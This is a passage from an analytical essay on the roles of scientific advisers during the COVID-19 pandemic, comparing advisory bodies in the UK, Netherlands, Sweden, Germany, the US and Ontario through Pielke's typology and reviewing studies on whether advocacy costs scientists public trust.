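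On 4 February 2021 the Red Team announced that it would stop publishing advice. The group wrote that the cabinet had chosen its strategy and was accountable to parliament for it, and that repeating the same advice would be "nagging, whining or activism" and would add to unrest. Baidjoe told the Tweede Kamer that the group had given all its advice and that ministers had begun to pick selectively between the two teams. The group's standing had also fallen in January, when the press criticised it for proposing to keep the old and vulnerable apart from the young. The proposal was hard to reconcile with what the group had said about isolation in October.

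Few advocates stop because they have lost the argument, and it was unusually modest of the group to do so, but its reasons were muddled. It dissolved later in 2021, and in its farewell statement, C19RedTeam's *Afscheid*, it declared that the remaining choices were "fundamentally political", above all whether it was ethical to let the virus circulate, and that it had no business in that discussion. But it had been part of that discussion from the start, because campaigning for containment meant opposing letting the virus circulate. The group also claimed in the statement that its advice was one hundred percent independent. Pielke had preferred the Red Team's account of itself to Independent SAGE's, but by the end the two groups described themselves in much the same way.

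### Sweden: when the experts decide

Dutch ministers made the decisions after listening to the OMT, but Swedish ministers left many decisions to an expert body, the Public Health Agency. The agency issued the national recommendations, wrote some of the binding rules and proposed most of the measures that needed the government's approval. Its state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, who took part in Johnson's meeting of September 2020, explained the policy to the public almost daily.

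The Swedish constitution partly explains this, because it forbids ministers to tell an agency how to decide an individual case or apply a law. But the government's deference early in the pandemic was largely a choice, since it could still reject the agency's proposals or ask parliament for new powers. From late 2020 it did more itself. In November it limited public gatherings to eight people, and in January 2021 a temporary pandemic law allowed it to close shops and other venues.

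All four of Pielke's roles assume that an expert advises and somebody else decides, so the Swedish agency fits none of them. It comes closest to the doctor whom frightened parents ask to make every decision. Since the agency had been left to choose the policy, it makes little sense to accuse it of stealth issue advocacy merely for settling on one. It matters more whether the agency gave its reasons and whether anyone could overrule it.

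The agency's critics saw this as early as April 2020, when 22 researchers wrote in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* that the agency had failed and that politicians must step in. Several of them later formed the Science Forum COVID-19, which campaigned for stricter measures. The April article was partly about who should govern, and an elected minister could have agreed to take charge while rejecting the stricter measures.

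The Science Forum was less clear about its own role. Pielke quotes its mission, "to save lives and prevent all forms of suffering", and its promise of "an unbiased assessment" of the scientific discussion. Nearly everyone wants to save lives, but no pandemic policy can prevent all forms of suffering, because restrictions cause suffering too. A group that wants stricter rules has already decided how to weigh the suffering they cause against the suffering they prevent, so Pielke is right that the Forum could not also be unbiased, at least about policy.

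The government appointed a Corona Commission, which delivered its final report in February 2022. The commission thought Sweden had been broadly right to rely on advice that people followed voluntarily, but found that it should have taken earlier and more intrusive measures in February and March 2020. It sharply criticised the government for depending too one-sidedly on the agency, and said ministers should have led from the beginning. The agency's assessments were ultimately the responsibility of one person, its director-general, and the commission called this arrangement unsatisfactory in a serious crisis.

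The commission could approve of much of the policy and still object to how Sweden arrived at it, because the lack of accountability did not depend on whether the agency chose well. Voters had no direct way to remove the people responsible, and ministers could blame the experts if the policy failed.

### Germany: separate in law

German law separates advice from decision-making more clearly. The Protection Against Infection Act of 2001 names the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health institute, as the main body advising the authorities on serious infectious diseases. The 16 states hold most of the power to impose restrictions, and during the pandemic they agreed on many restrictions in meetings with Chancellor Angela Merkel.

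Jarman, Falkenbach and colleagues (2024), in *From evidence to advice in France, Germany, and the UK*, found that heads of government in all three countries had reason to prefer private advice tailored to their needs. The UK government chose which questions SAGE would answer and at first kept its membership secret. France already had several public health agencies but set up a Scientific Council in March 2020, where the agencies' representatives could watch but not join the debate. President Macron openly went against his scientific committees when he refused a third lockdown in January 2021. By then the Defence Council, a body designed for terrorist attacks and military threats, was making most strategic decisions, and its proceedings were confidential.

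The German institute, by contrast, had a task defined by law and published daily reports, risk assessments and guidelines. Jarman and colleagues argue that this let voters see what the government had been told. It may also have helped the states act together, since premiers who could read the reasons for a measure needed less persuading.

The argument is sensible, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. The study traces events in three countries that differed in many other ways, and it does not measure how good their policies were. Jarman and colleagues say only that the German system "probably contributed usefully to policymaking". German openness also had limits. The Robert Koch Institute's internal crisis minutes did not come out until 2024, after an online magazine sued for them. Germany's ministries spent €433 million on consultants in 2020, 46% more than the year before, and often disclosed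 little about the advice they received.

Jarman and colleagues also found that the German advisers did not volunteer answers outside their formal remit. The Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, had a much wider remit. On 8 December 2020, with infections high and vaccines expected within weeks, it published a short statement calling for a hard lockdown, which it described as absolutely necessary from a scientific point of view. It recommended that from 14 December pupils should no longer have to attend school in person and people should work from home wherever possible, and that all non-essential shops should close from Christmas Eve until at least 10 January.

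Merkel defended the recommendation in parliament the next day, comparing scientific findings to gravity and the speed of light. On 13 December she and the state premiers agreed on a lockdown, which began three days later.

Michael Esfeld, a philosopher of science at the University of Lausanne and a member of the academy, wrote to its president asking him to withdraw the statement. He objected that no policy can be scientifically necessary. Researchers disagreed about how well lockdowns worked, and even if they had agreed, someone would still have had to weigh the deaths a lockdown might prevent against the harm it would do.

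Esfeld was right about the wording, whether or not the lockdown was justified. The academy chose the question, offered one course of action and presented it as what science required, which meets the wider definition of stealth issue advocacy. As with the 2030 climate target, the claim was missing a condition: a hard lockdown was necessary if the country wanted infections to fall quickly before the vaccines arrived.

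Merkel and the premiers made the decision themselves and shut the shops earlier than the academy had proposed, so Esfeld's objection does not show that the academy took the decision away from politicians. The formal separation worked as the law intended. But such a law only settles who has the power to decide, and does not stop advisers from describing their preferences as findings. Merkel's comparison with gravity added to the confusion between the two, because accepting gravity does not require anyone to weigh costs and benefits.

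### The United States: individuals in place of a committee

The Leopoldina's statement at least came from a recognised body. Pielke, in *The Incredible Absence of U.S. Science Advice and the Covid-19 Pandemic*, found that the United States had no high-level government committee to provide expert advice on the response when the virus arrived in early 2020. The country did have long-standing committees on vaccines, which he thinks performed well, and enormous public health expertise. In 2019 an international index had ranked it the best prepared nation in the world for a pandemic. But it lacked a body to advise on broader questions, such as when to open schools. Pielke (2021), in *Science Advice and Trust in the U.S. During the Pandemic*, described the country as "almost alone" in this. Japan, for instance, had written scientific advice into a 2012 law after its experience with swine flu.

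Pielke blames several presidents. George W. Bush read a history of the 1918 influenza in the summer of 2005 and launched a national pandemic strategy that autumn, but the strategy made no lasting provision for scientific advice. Attention rose again with swine flu in 2009 and then collapsed. Pielke counted uses of the word "pandemic" in the work of the federal government's more than 1,000 advisory committees and found very few from 2012 to 2019. This is a crude measure of preparation, since a government that had already made good plans would have less need to discuss them, but in this case there was still no pandemic advisory committee at the end of that period.

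The White House did set up a Coronavirus Task Force, but Pielke does not count it as an advisory body, because its job was to lead the response and all its members except Anthony Fauci were political appointees. The administration also asked the National Academy of Sciences for a standing committee on emerging diseases, which did very little after an initial burst of activity. This suggests that setting up a committee is not enough unless somebody in power wants its advice.

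In practice the public heard from individuals who each had several jobs. Fauci ran the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which funds research. He also sat on the task force, advised President Trump and answered factual questions on television. Deborah Birx coordinated the task force and assembled its data. She also travelled the country urging governors to adopt measures such as mask mandates, so she might act as an arbiter for the president and an advocate in a state capital in the same week.

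Birx's memoir, *Silent Invasion* (2022), shows how this could go wrong. She recalls that as soon as the White House had agreed to 15 days of restrictions in March 2020, she began working out how to extend them. Even if she was right that 15 days would be too short, a president deciding whether to accept a brief shutdown needed to know that his adviser saw it as the start of a long one. If a committee had written down its reasoning, she would have found it harder to keep that view to herself.

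Advice about masks caused a similar problem. Pielke lists the early official advice against wearing them as a case of science "mis-used as a façade" to protect short supplies for health workers. In March 2020 Fauci told CBS that people had no reason to walk around wearing masks. Pielke's charge is a little harsh on Fauci, who agreed in the same interview that buying masks could cause a shortage for those who needed them. But Fauci mixed a claim about whether masks work with a judgement about who should have them first, and many viewers remembered only the claim about whether they work.

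Scott Atlas, a radiologist and health policy fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, was an outside critic who had argued on television against lockdowns before Trump made him an adviser in August 2020. Pielke calls this "a sort of hostile take-over" by a disloyal opposition, because Atlas had attacked the legitimacy of the government's experts and not only their policies. Atlas's views were a legitimate minority position, and Johnson heard similar ones from Gupta a month later, but in a meeting with scientists who disagreed. Trump took on an advocate whose opinions suited him, and had no committee through which other scientists could test them.

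Pielke links the attacks on official experts to a collapse of public trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and in Fauci during 2020. KFF, a health research organisation, asked Americans how much they trusted various sources to provide reliable information about the virus. The share who trusted Fauci a great deal or a fair amount fell from 78% in April to 68% in September, and the share who trusted the CDC fell from 83% to 67%. In September, 53% had the same level of trust in Birx.

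The averages hide opposite trends in the two parties. Trust in Fauci fell from 77% to 48% among Republicans but rose from 80% to 86% among Democrats, so Pielke's description of the collapse in trust as "across-the-board" does not fit Fauci.

The timing is also a problem for Pielke, because Atlas had been in the White House for only a few weeks when KFF ran its September survey. His work there can explain little of the fall in trust. Trump's own criticism of Fauci, the reversal on masks and months of restrictions all came earlier, and two surveys cannot separate their effects. KFF also did not ask people what role they thought Fauci was playing. A Republican who stopped trusting him may have decided that he was a disguised advocate, or may have followed the president.

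## What the pandemic cases share, and objections to the typology

Hardly any of the bodies in the table below acted as an honest broker, and several did not act as they had promised. The United States is missing because it had no comparable committee.

| Body | Declared role | Role in practice | Who set the question | Several options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, January to March 2020 | Science arbiter | Mostly arbiter, but recommending specific measures by mid-March | Mostly government, with additions by modellers | Many measures, but little detailed work on a lockdown |
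| SAGE, September 2020 | Science arbiter | Issue advocate for a quick, broad response | Government set the aim and SAGE chose the measures | One package, with some details left open |
| Independent SAGE | Source of "unbiased advice" | Issue advocate, mostly open; sometimes an arbiter | The group | Rarely |
| Outbreak Management Team, Netherlands | Science arbiter | Arbiter, drifting towards advocacy | Mostly government | Three strategies in March 2020, two of which its chair thought unworkable |
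| Red Team, Netherlands | Unofficial opposition | Issue advocate, mostly open | The group | No |
| Public Health Agency, Sweden | Expert agency | Decision-maker on many measures | The agency | Not where it made the decision itself |
| Science Forum COVID-19, Sweden | "Unbiased" assessor of the science | Issue advocate for stricter measures | The group | No |
| Leopoldina, Germany, December 2020 | National science academy | Stealth issue advocate, on the wider definition | The academy | No |

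Independent SAGE, the Red Team, the Science Forum and the Leopoldina each chose their own questions and argued for a particular policy. This is unsurprising, because experts seldom volunteer advice unless they want something to change. SAGE and the Dutch Outbreak Management Team (OMT), which worked mainly on their governments' questions, began closer to arbitration and moved towards recommending policies.

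In the Dutch case, the public's values had shifted too. In *The Dutch see Red*, Aarts, Gerth and colleagues (2022) describe broad agreement during the first wave that saving lives came first. Jaap van Dissel, the OMT's chair, could then call managing the epidemic a fairly straightforward technical question. By the autumn, people disagreed about how much more disruption to accept, and advisers giving the same kind of advice now seemed to be taking a side.

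In May 2020, for example, the OMT found too little evidence that non-medical masks worked in public spaces, and feared that people wearing them would stop keeping their distance. The Red Team wanted masks to be compulsory as a precaution. Asking for solid evidence before imposing a rule is reasonable, but it implies a value judgement that a useless rule would be worse than a missed chance to prevent infections. The OMT nevertheless presented its position as a reading of the evidence.

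These patterns have exceptions. Independent SAGE backed the government on the gap between vaccine doses after examining the evidence. John Edmunds gave the clearest comparison of options in September 2020 while openly campaigning for one of them. The Red Team, unlike most of the others, told everyone from the start that it was an opposition.

The table is also skewed towards troubled cases, since it contains the bodies that people argued about most. Pielke, in *Improve how science advice is provided to governments* (2023), thinks that advisory bodies generally work well on narrower subjects such as vaccine approval. A table of vaccine committees would probably contain many more arbiters.

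### No list of options is neutral

A government can combine a dozen measures against an epidemic in thousands of ways, and no minister can read about them all. Somebody has to shorten the list by judging which policies are realistic or decent. Because ministers seldom choose a policy that nobody has shown them, an honest broker who shortens the list influences their decision before they begin to make it.

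On 11 February 2020, SAGE recorded that it was "not possible" to add COVID-19 testing to ordinary flu testing in time for the next winter. Birch points out that the country did manage it once the government made testing a priority. SAGE's apparently factual claim about laboratories depended on a guess about politics.

Melanie Smallman, of University College London, saw the same difficulty while working for government scientific advisers in the mid-2000s. Her colleagues tried to split their submissions to ministers into a publishable science paper and a confidential policy paper. They gave up after several months because the science paper always revealed the policy. Policy direction had shaped which questions they asked and which research they used.

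Her other example is bovine tuberculosis. An independent group reported in 2007 that testing cattle and controlling their movement would work better than culling badgers. Sir David King, then the government's chief scientific adviser, convened a second panel, which recommended culling where infection was high. The second panel had looked only at the effects of culling and had not compared it with alternatives such as vaccination, so even honest members would have been unlikely to recommend anything else.

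Bruce Smith reviewed Pielke's book in *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* (2008), published in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. He concluded that the honest broker was "a unicorn" and doubted that anyone in Washington lacked institutional interests and predisposing values.

Pielke can accept nearly all of this, because he defines the broker's job as widening or clarifying the choice, which is a matter of degree. A minister with four policies to consider has more choice than a minister with one, even if the adviser wrongly left out a fifth. The broker can also name the policies left off the list, explain why, and ask whether the minister wants to reconsider any of them. A committee whose members have different politics is more likely to notice a missing policy.

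The objection does show that brokers, like advocates, must state their values. A list is not trustworthy merely because it has several items.

### One body, several roles

The table puts each body in one or two roles, but researchers using Pielke's definitions disagree about where the bodies belong. Aarts and colleagues found signs of all four roles in the OMT within a year. In *Evaluation of science advice during the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden*, Brusselaers, Steadson and colleagues (2022) describe the Science Forum's members as pure scientists because they mainly presented evidence and had little experience of policy. Pielke regards the same group as experts with a political agenda.

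Individuals are no easier to classify. *From SARS to COVID-19*, a study of Hong Kong, describes a panel of government-appointed experts who taught the public about the virus, spoke for the government, served as its scapegoats and publicly criticised its policies.

A survey by Bienzeisler (2025), in *Of Issue Advocates and Honest Brokers*, may count against Pielke's typology. He asked 205 American and 174 German scientists who had published on COVID-19 how they saw their part in public debates, and grouped them statistically by their answers to nine statements. Only 14% were classed as issue advocates and 12% as honest brokers. The largest group, 45%, took a moderate part in politics and seemed ambivalent about it. Another 29% said they kept out of politics but still thought their expertise should guide policy.

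These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Fewer than one in ten of the scientists Bienzeisler approached took part, and those who did may not act as they describe themselves. None of the nine statements was about whether the scientist offers decision-makers several options, which is what makes someone an honest broker. His "honest brokers" avoid politics and make modest claims for their own expertise, which could equally describe a pure scientist.

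The 29% of scientists who feel neutral, and also feel entitled to show politicians the way forward, could easily present a preference as a fact without noticing. Bienzeisler found no sign that they would do it on purpose. In an experiment, he showed scientists different findings about whether the pandemic was over and asked how important it was to draw out the lessons for policy. Their answers did not depend on whether the finding suited their own view of restrictions.

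The best reply to this objection is to apply the labels to single acts of advice. Smith's review contains an example, though he uses it to make a different point. At a conference in 2003 he asked two senior staff members of a congressional science committee, a Republican and a Democrat, whom they would turn to first for scientific advice. Both chose their favourite lobbyist, who would explain both sides fairly because a lobbyist caught giving false information would be ruined. A lobbyist is an advocate by profession but acts as a broker when explaining both sides to a staff member.

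Labelling each act by role works well for people reading the record afterwards, but it is less help to someone watching the news, who hears "SAGE says" and cannot tell which role each statement reflects. The advisory body itself has to say when it is answering a question and when it is recommending something.

Few advisory bodies fitted a single role, partly because nobody had told them what their job was. For *Following the science?*, Colman, Wanat and colleagues (2021) interviewed scientists on government advisory boards in five European countries, who described new roles with unclear boundaries. Pielke found that during the pandemic people rarely asked whether advisers should answer questions, recommend a policy or set out several. He wants governments to specify this in written terms of reference. When drafting these, a minister and a scientist could use the four roles to agree on the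 job in advance, even if no committee ever fitted one of them perfectly.

### Close to ministers, or free to criticise them

Smith also argued that scientists' ideas about their own role hardly matter, because scientists play a minor part and politicians will use anyone who helps their cause. This was untrue of Sweden during the pandemic, where an expert agency wrote some of the rules. But he was right that advisers' intentions are not all that matters. Their position matters too, and Pielke's four roles leave it out.

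The law can make a policy decision depend on a factual finding. In *Devaluing Science* (2007), a review of Pielke's book in The New Atlantis, Jonathan Adler notes that the US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate a pollutant once it finds a risk to public health. A scientist who answers only the factual question has therefore largely settled the policy, which gives opponents of regulation a strong reason to attack the science.

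An adviser's distance from ministers matters as well. Tuohy, Bevan and Brown (2023), in *Institutional boundaries and the challenges of aligning science advice and policy dynamics*, compared SAGE with its counterpart in Ontario. SAGE's place inside government gave it direct access to ministers but no platform for criticising policy.

Ontario had nothing like SAGE when the virus arrived. The provincial government improvised, and by the end of August 2020 the auditor general counted 25 sub-groups with more than 500 participants. Some of them existed only on paper. Meanwhile, modellers from four universities organised themselves into a group in March, and a broader committee, the Ontario Science Advisory Table, followed in June. An academic and a senior public health official co-chaired it, and the University of Toronto's school of public health effectively ran it. The government supplied data,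 but the committee's rules required it to publish summaries of its evidence soon after ministers received them.

In April 2021 the Ontario committee publicly criticised the government's policy, listing what would work against the virus and what would not. The government soon reversed several of its measures. When the premier publicly asked for advice on schools, the committee joined children's hospitals and medical associations in urging him to reopen them, but they stayed closed. The committee's independence let voters see what advice ministers were rejecting, even though it did not make ministers follow that advice.

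This freedom had drawbacks. The committee started five months later than SAGE and never obtained a permanent mandate. Tuohy and colleagues think its university base left it with little leverage when it needed such a mandate. One of the three authors works at the school that ran the committee, so the comparison is not entirely disinterested, but their conclusions are careful. The UK's excess death rate was an estimated 2.4 to 3.3 times Canada's, and they do not attribute the difference to the advice because the two countries differed in too many other ways.

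Studies elsewhere describe the same trade-off. *There Is No One Truth*, a study of German advisory committees, warns that a committee with closer ties to decision-makers may lose its role as an independent broker. Weinkle (2022) found that advisers in North Carolina had a fluid relationship with the governor. People credited it with producing a balanced response, but outsiders found it hard to see who had advised what as a result.

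An adviser's closeness to the government matters less when both want the same thing. Downing Street controlled what Kate Bingham, the chair of the UK's Vaccine Taskforce, could say in public. Even so, by March 2021 the UK had secured early access to 457 million doses of eight vaccines. Bingham needed money and quick approvals far more than she needed freedom to criticise. An adviser who may have to say that the government's policy will fail needs that freedom more.

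Pielke could fairly reply that an adviser's distance from government is separate from the choice of role. The Leopoldina was independent and still offered a single policy in the name of science, while a committee inside government could set out several. But his typology is incomplete unless it also accounts for distance from government, and the four questions for judging an advisory body need a fifth, which is whether the body could publish its advice without the government's permission.

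### When an emergency seems to require a recommendation

Science arbiters and honest brokers leave decisions to others, which can look irresponsible when hospitals are about to overflow. Birch (2021), in *Science and policy in extremis*, argues that scientific advisers may tell ministers what to do in such a crisis.

He distinguishes two kinds of advice. Normatively light advice, which both arbiters and brokers give, describes what to expect from a policy ("if you do this, we expect that to happen") without recommending one. Normatively heavy advice recommends a specific policy ("do this"). Light advice still contains value judgements, since the adviser has to leave some policies out.

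SAGE moved from one kind to the other within a fortnight, often in language that blurred the difference. A draft of 4 March 2020 said SAGE had not recommended any package of measures. The next day's minutes said that "the science supports" isolating households. By 9 March a draft called it "ideal" to use only some of the available measures, which amounted to advice against using them all. A week later the modellers of SPI-M-O agreed that ministers should add school closures and general social distancing "as soon as practical".

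Birch thinks advice should normally be light, for the sake of accountability. Suppose a government must choose between closing schools and letting hospitals fill up. The choice depends partly on forecasts and partly on how bad each outcome would be, so Birch calls it a mixed judgement. If advisers make that judgement and ministers just accept it, voters cannot remove the people who made it, and ministers can explain their decision only by saying that they trusted the experts. Birch calls this an accountability gap, because nobody has to defend the values behind the policy.

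His case for an exception begins with how advice works on the person who receives it. A clear instruction is much more likely to produce a particular action than a complicated account of several possibilities, which a minister may misunderstand. Usually it is more important to keep the decision accountable than to get a particular result. Birch thinks this can reverse when three conditions hold:

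1. The adviser has good reason to believe that one action is the best available way to avert a terrible outcome.
2. Setting out the alternatives without recommending one would not reliably lead to that action.
3. The outcome would be so catastrophic for society that the need to avert it overrides the adviser's usual obligations, including accountability.

The idea comes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that leaders may break ordinary moral rules in a "supreme emergency". For Birch, such an emergency exists when a significant fraction of a country's citizens are in immediate danger of death and the country has no plan for managing the risk.

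Birch's main example is 16 March 2020. Hundreds of thousands of lives were at stake, and ministers had political reasons to resist an abrupt change of strategy. Critics say the Imperial College model relied on assumptions too tentative to justify the recommendation based on it. Birch answers that the evidence of danger to hospitals did not depend on that model, since other models and the news from Wuhan and Lombardy also indicated it.

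Pielke already regards issue advocacy as legitimate, so none of this refutes him. Birch claims that a committee appointed as a science arbiter may sometimes become an advocate, and I find no good reason to deny that for that date.

But SAGE had also made a bad recommendation on 5 March. It favoured slowing the epidemic without stopping it, because its scientists feared that stopping it would bring a worse wave in the autumn. Birch accepts that his second and third conditions were plausibly met that day too. He says the first was not, because SAGE had relied on one set of pessimistic assumptions. It assumed that restrictions could last only 13 to 17 weeks and that no vaccine would arrive in time.

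The scientists did not know that their belief was unjustified. The recommendation Birch rejects and the one he defends were only 11 days apart, and an adviser could sincerely have thought the conditions held both times. "Good reason to believe" is the right standard for judging advisers afterwards, but it does little to help them avoid mistakes at the time.

As a safeguard, Birch sensibly proposes that advisers who recommend a policy should also describe the circumstances in which people would seriously regret it. On 5 March, SAGE would have had to say that if a vaccine came sooner than expected, SAGE's milder strategy might have led to tens of thousands of deaths that a stricter one would have prevented. A minister could then have asked how sure SAGE was about when a vaccine would arrive.

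Advisers can also recommend a policy without hiding the others. They could describe three packages with their likely consequences, recommend one, and explain how they had ranked the harms. Ministers would still have to explain why they preferred the recommended package to the alternatives.

Birch might worry that this makes it too easy for ministers to avoid acting. He thinks SAGE's shortlist of September 2020 did that, and that SAGE could have recommended all five measures outright, so that the government had to adopt them or visibly ignore its scientists. But Edmunds's equally blunt appeal the day before had not persuaded Johnson, and nobody outside government could have seen the refusal until the minutes were published three weeks later. Blunter wording might have helped a little, but prompt publication would probably have helped more.

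### An emergency that lasts two years

The danger from Pielke's tornado passes in minutes, but SAGE worked on the pandemic for two years. If the emergency exception had applied throughout, heavy advice would have become the norm, and the accountability gap would have lasted almost half a parliamentary term.

Birch's definition requires that no plan exist, which seems to prevent this only if the government makes one. Britain had no adequate plan in March 2020, but by September the government had had six months to make one. If it had failed to, the definition would still be met, and ministers could prolong the emergency by neglecting to plan. Birch treats September as another grave emergency.

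The exception would be better applied to a decision than to a period. In mid-March advisers had days, and a long comparison of policies carried a real risk of more deaths. Over the summer they had months to prepare one. By then the public also knew what a lockdown was like, and could judge much better how many more weeks of it they would accept to prevent a given number of deaths. An adviser who makes an urgent recommendation should therefore return with options as soon as there is time, including options for ending the policy.

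### Who decides that it is an emergency?

In Birch's account, the adviser judges whether all three conditions hold. This makes the comparison with Walzer less reassuring, because Walzer's leader may break the rules but answers to the public afterwards, while a scientific adviser who claims the same exception does not.

The second condition is the most worrying. Ministers who see the alternatives may fail to choose the adviser's preferred action because they misunderstand the forecast, or because they understand it but rank the harms differently. A plain recommendation is a fair remedy for misunderstanding. But Birch also counts the possibility that ministers would not make "the same mixed judgements" as the scientists, so disagreement with elected politicians about values becomes a reason to press them harder. A scientist who believed that lockdowns would ruin millions of lives could apply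 the same three conditions and recommend the opposite policy.

Advisers are also badly placed to predict what ministers will do with their advice. For *Challenges to Evidence-Informed Decision-Making in the Context of Pandemics*, Vickery, Atkinson and colleagues (2022) interviewed 27 experts who had advised on COVID-19 in 11 countries. More than half said that decision-makers had to weigh many kinds of evidence and points of view, and interviewees recognised that their own recommendation was often a small part of the decision. More than a third found the process unclear or opaque. An American adviser said that officials ask what you think and then act, but "they never tell you how, if at all," your answer influenced them.

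Some interviewees adjusted to politics. A Canadian said that "you can't be a purist" and that advisers had to understand what was politically feasible. This is practical advice, but the same thinking led British modellers to neglect lockdowns. A Colombian said that other researchers were making different recommendations, and decision-makers might take one of those as the evidence they needed. If several experts each decide that the emergency entitles them to tell ministers what to do, ministers must again choose between scientists.

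Vickery and colleagues found many of their interviewees through professional networks, spoke to no policymakers, and asked about handling evidence rather than Pielke's roles. Their study cannot show how common these experiences were. But an adviser who never learns what happened to their last advice has little reason to be confident that setting out the options again would fail.

In Birch's defence, advisers only recommend, and ministers can refuse, so advisers need not meet as strict a test as a wartime leader choosing whom to endanger. This defence works best when ministers can get a second opinion and the public can read the original advice. Advisers who believe that the usual norm no longer applies should say so openly and explain why, so that ministers and other scientists can challenge them.

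### The adviser nobody asked

A strict science arbiter who foresaw mass deaths would say nothing about them until a minister asked. Bienzeisler finds it implausible that any scientist would stay passive in a pandemic, and requiring them to do so would be deeply wrong.

The norm of light advice governs who ranks the harms, and it leaves anyone free to raise a subject. An adviser can tell ministers, unasked, that "if people's contacts stay as they are, half a million may die", because this is a conditional forecast and recommends nothing. An honest broker is supposed to volunteer such forecasts anyway. Edmunds and his colleagues could have modelled a full lockdown in February and sent ministers the results without endorsing one.

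If ministers ignore the warning, the adviser should first make sure that they have understood it, then privately recommend a policy, stating the values and possible regrets involved. After that, the adviser can openly advocate the policy in public. An insider, in Cairney's sense, may lose access to ministers by doing this, whereas the Ontario committee could speak out more easily because it had its own platform. But access is of little use to an adviser whose warnings are ignored, and a scientist with good reason to expect hundreds of thousands of deaths should be willing to lose it.

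## Whether advocacy costs scientists public trust

Advisers who campaign openly risk losing access to ministers, and the usual argument against advocacy is that it also reduces public trust in scientists. *Science shouldn't be political* (2026), for example, concludes that scientists should generally avoid political involvement to protect public support for research. The 47 climate scientists interviewed for *Advocacy* raised concerns about credibility with the public and with colleagues, who might doubt an advocate's objectivity.

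Advocacy could reduce people's trust in the scientist who speaks out or in scientists generally, or make them less willing to accept the message. One of these effects can happen without the others. For example, a patient can dislike a campaigning doctor and still take the medicine.

### Trust in the scientist

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. A team member describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, and The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy* gives the sample as 1,235 people. The researchers randomly varied the post across six levels of advocacy. In the mildest version, Wilson reported recent evidence, such as carbon dioxide passing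 400 parts per million. In others, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for unspecified action, or argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power stations or building more nuclear ones. Participants then rated his competence, integrity and goodwill.

Only the call for nuclear power lowered Wilson's credibility, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* reports that the fall was slight. The researchers, who published their results in 2017, suspected that people were reacting to nuclear power rather than to advocacy itself. Participants also found Wilson no more credible when he acted as an honest broker, going through the risks and benefits of several policies, than when he called for action.

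Only about 200 people read each version, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Participants also rated every post as more scientific than political, so even the strongest advocacy may have struck them as mild. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings but warned colleagues that they should not be "mistaken as a green light". In *Controversy matters*, Kotcher's team then tested how much the controversy around a topic or a solution affects a scientist's credibility. Together, the two studies suggest that scientists lose credibility only when they advocate a very specific or highly controversial policy.

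*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Pielke's roles. Its 996 Dutch participants were given an article by a fictional professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version, the professor was a science arbiter and only explained the effects. In the other, he was an issue advocate who told everyone to remove their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own.

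Readers found the advocate slightly more credible, mainly because he seemed more sensitive. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005), but it was tiny, with average ratings between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7 in every group. The advocate's article was also more personal and informal, which readers may have liked more than the advocacy. The topic was garden tiles, which few people are angry about, so the result may not apply to more controversial issues.

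Readers who worried about climate change rated the advocate slightly more credible than the arbiter, and those who did not worry rated him slightly less credible. An advocate can therefore keep the same average credibility even as he loses credibility with the people who most need convincing.

Activism seems to damage scientists' credibility more than making a recommendation does. *Navigating the Credibility Risks of Environmental Scientists' Activism* reports two experiments in which people saw profiles of climate scientists. In the first, 491 participants judged a conventional activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical than a scientist who communicated with the public. In the second, 636 participants judged a scientist who had taken part in civil disobedience less competent and more hypocritical than one who only taught and did research.

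### How the scientist words the advice

Post and Bienzeisler (2024), in *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, kept the policy the same and varied how a scientist argued for it. They ran experiments on German disputes over pandemic school closures, domestic flights and the protection of wolves, with about 2,000 people for each dispute. Participants read a short news item quoting a fictional professor who supported one side or the other.

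Half the participants read an "epistocrat" version, in which Schmidt treated his findings as proof of what the government must do. On schools, he told politicians to "listen to the science". The other half read an "honest broker" version. Schmidt reported the same finding and saw good reasons for the same policy, but acknowledged other interests and said society should discuss how to weigh them. Participants then rated their trust in him and in his evidence on seven-point scales. The table shows how many points higher the ratings were for the broker version.

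| Policy Schmidt supported | Trust in Schmidt | Trust in his evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opening schools | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Closing schools | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Continuing domestic flights | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Banning domestic flights | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Shooting wolves | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Protecting wolves | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Both gains from Schmidt's support for opening schools, and the gain in trust in Schmidt from supporting closures, were small enough to be due to chance. The other gains were modest but fairly consistent, and generally largest among people who disliked the policy Schmidt supported.

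In the "honest broker" version, Schmidt argues for one policy but admits that other people may rank the harms differently, so he does not meet Pielke's definition of an honest broker and is closer to an open issue advocate. In the epistocrat version, he is a stealth issue advocate. The experiment is therefore good evidence for Pielke's view that stealth advocacy does more damage than open advocacy. It cannot show whether Schmidt would have kept more trust by recommending nothing, because he favoured a policy in every version.

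The wording made the least difference in the pandemic case, where people's existing views mattered far more. When Schmidt called for schools to close, someone who scored 6 out of 7 for supporting contact restrictions rated their trust in him about two points higher than someone who scored 2 did. Changing his wording raised trust by 0.15 points.

The two experiments in *Values in environmental research* suggest that scientists may lose credibility by acknowledging their values. The effect depended partly on whether the reader shared those values and on whether the scientist was recommending a policy or describing the evidence. The researchers add that scientists may have a duty to be open anyway. They are right, and openness is worth some loss of credibility.

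The public's expectations may also affect trust. Rabinovich and colleagues (2012), whose work van Sebille and colleagues summarise, found that scientists lost trust by sounding persuasive when the public expected them to inform, but not when they were open about their motives. If that holds outside the laboratory, Independent SAGE's promise of "unbiased advice" could have reduced trust in it more than its campaigning did.

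### Trust in science as a whole

Kotcher's team also asked about trust in scientists in general and found no noticeable loss, whatever Wilson had posted. A much larger experiment on a presidential endorsement had a different result.

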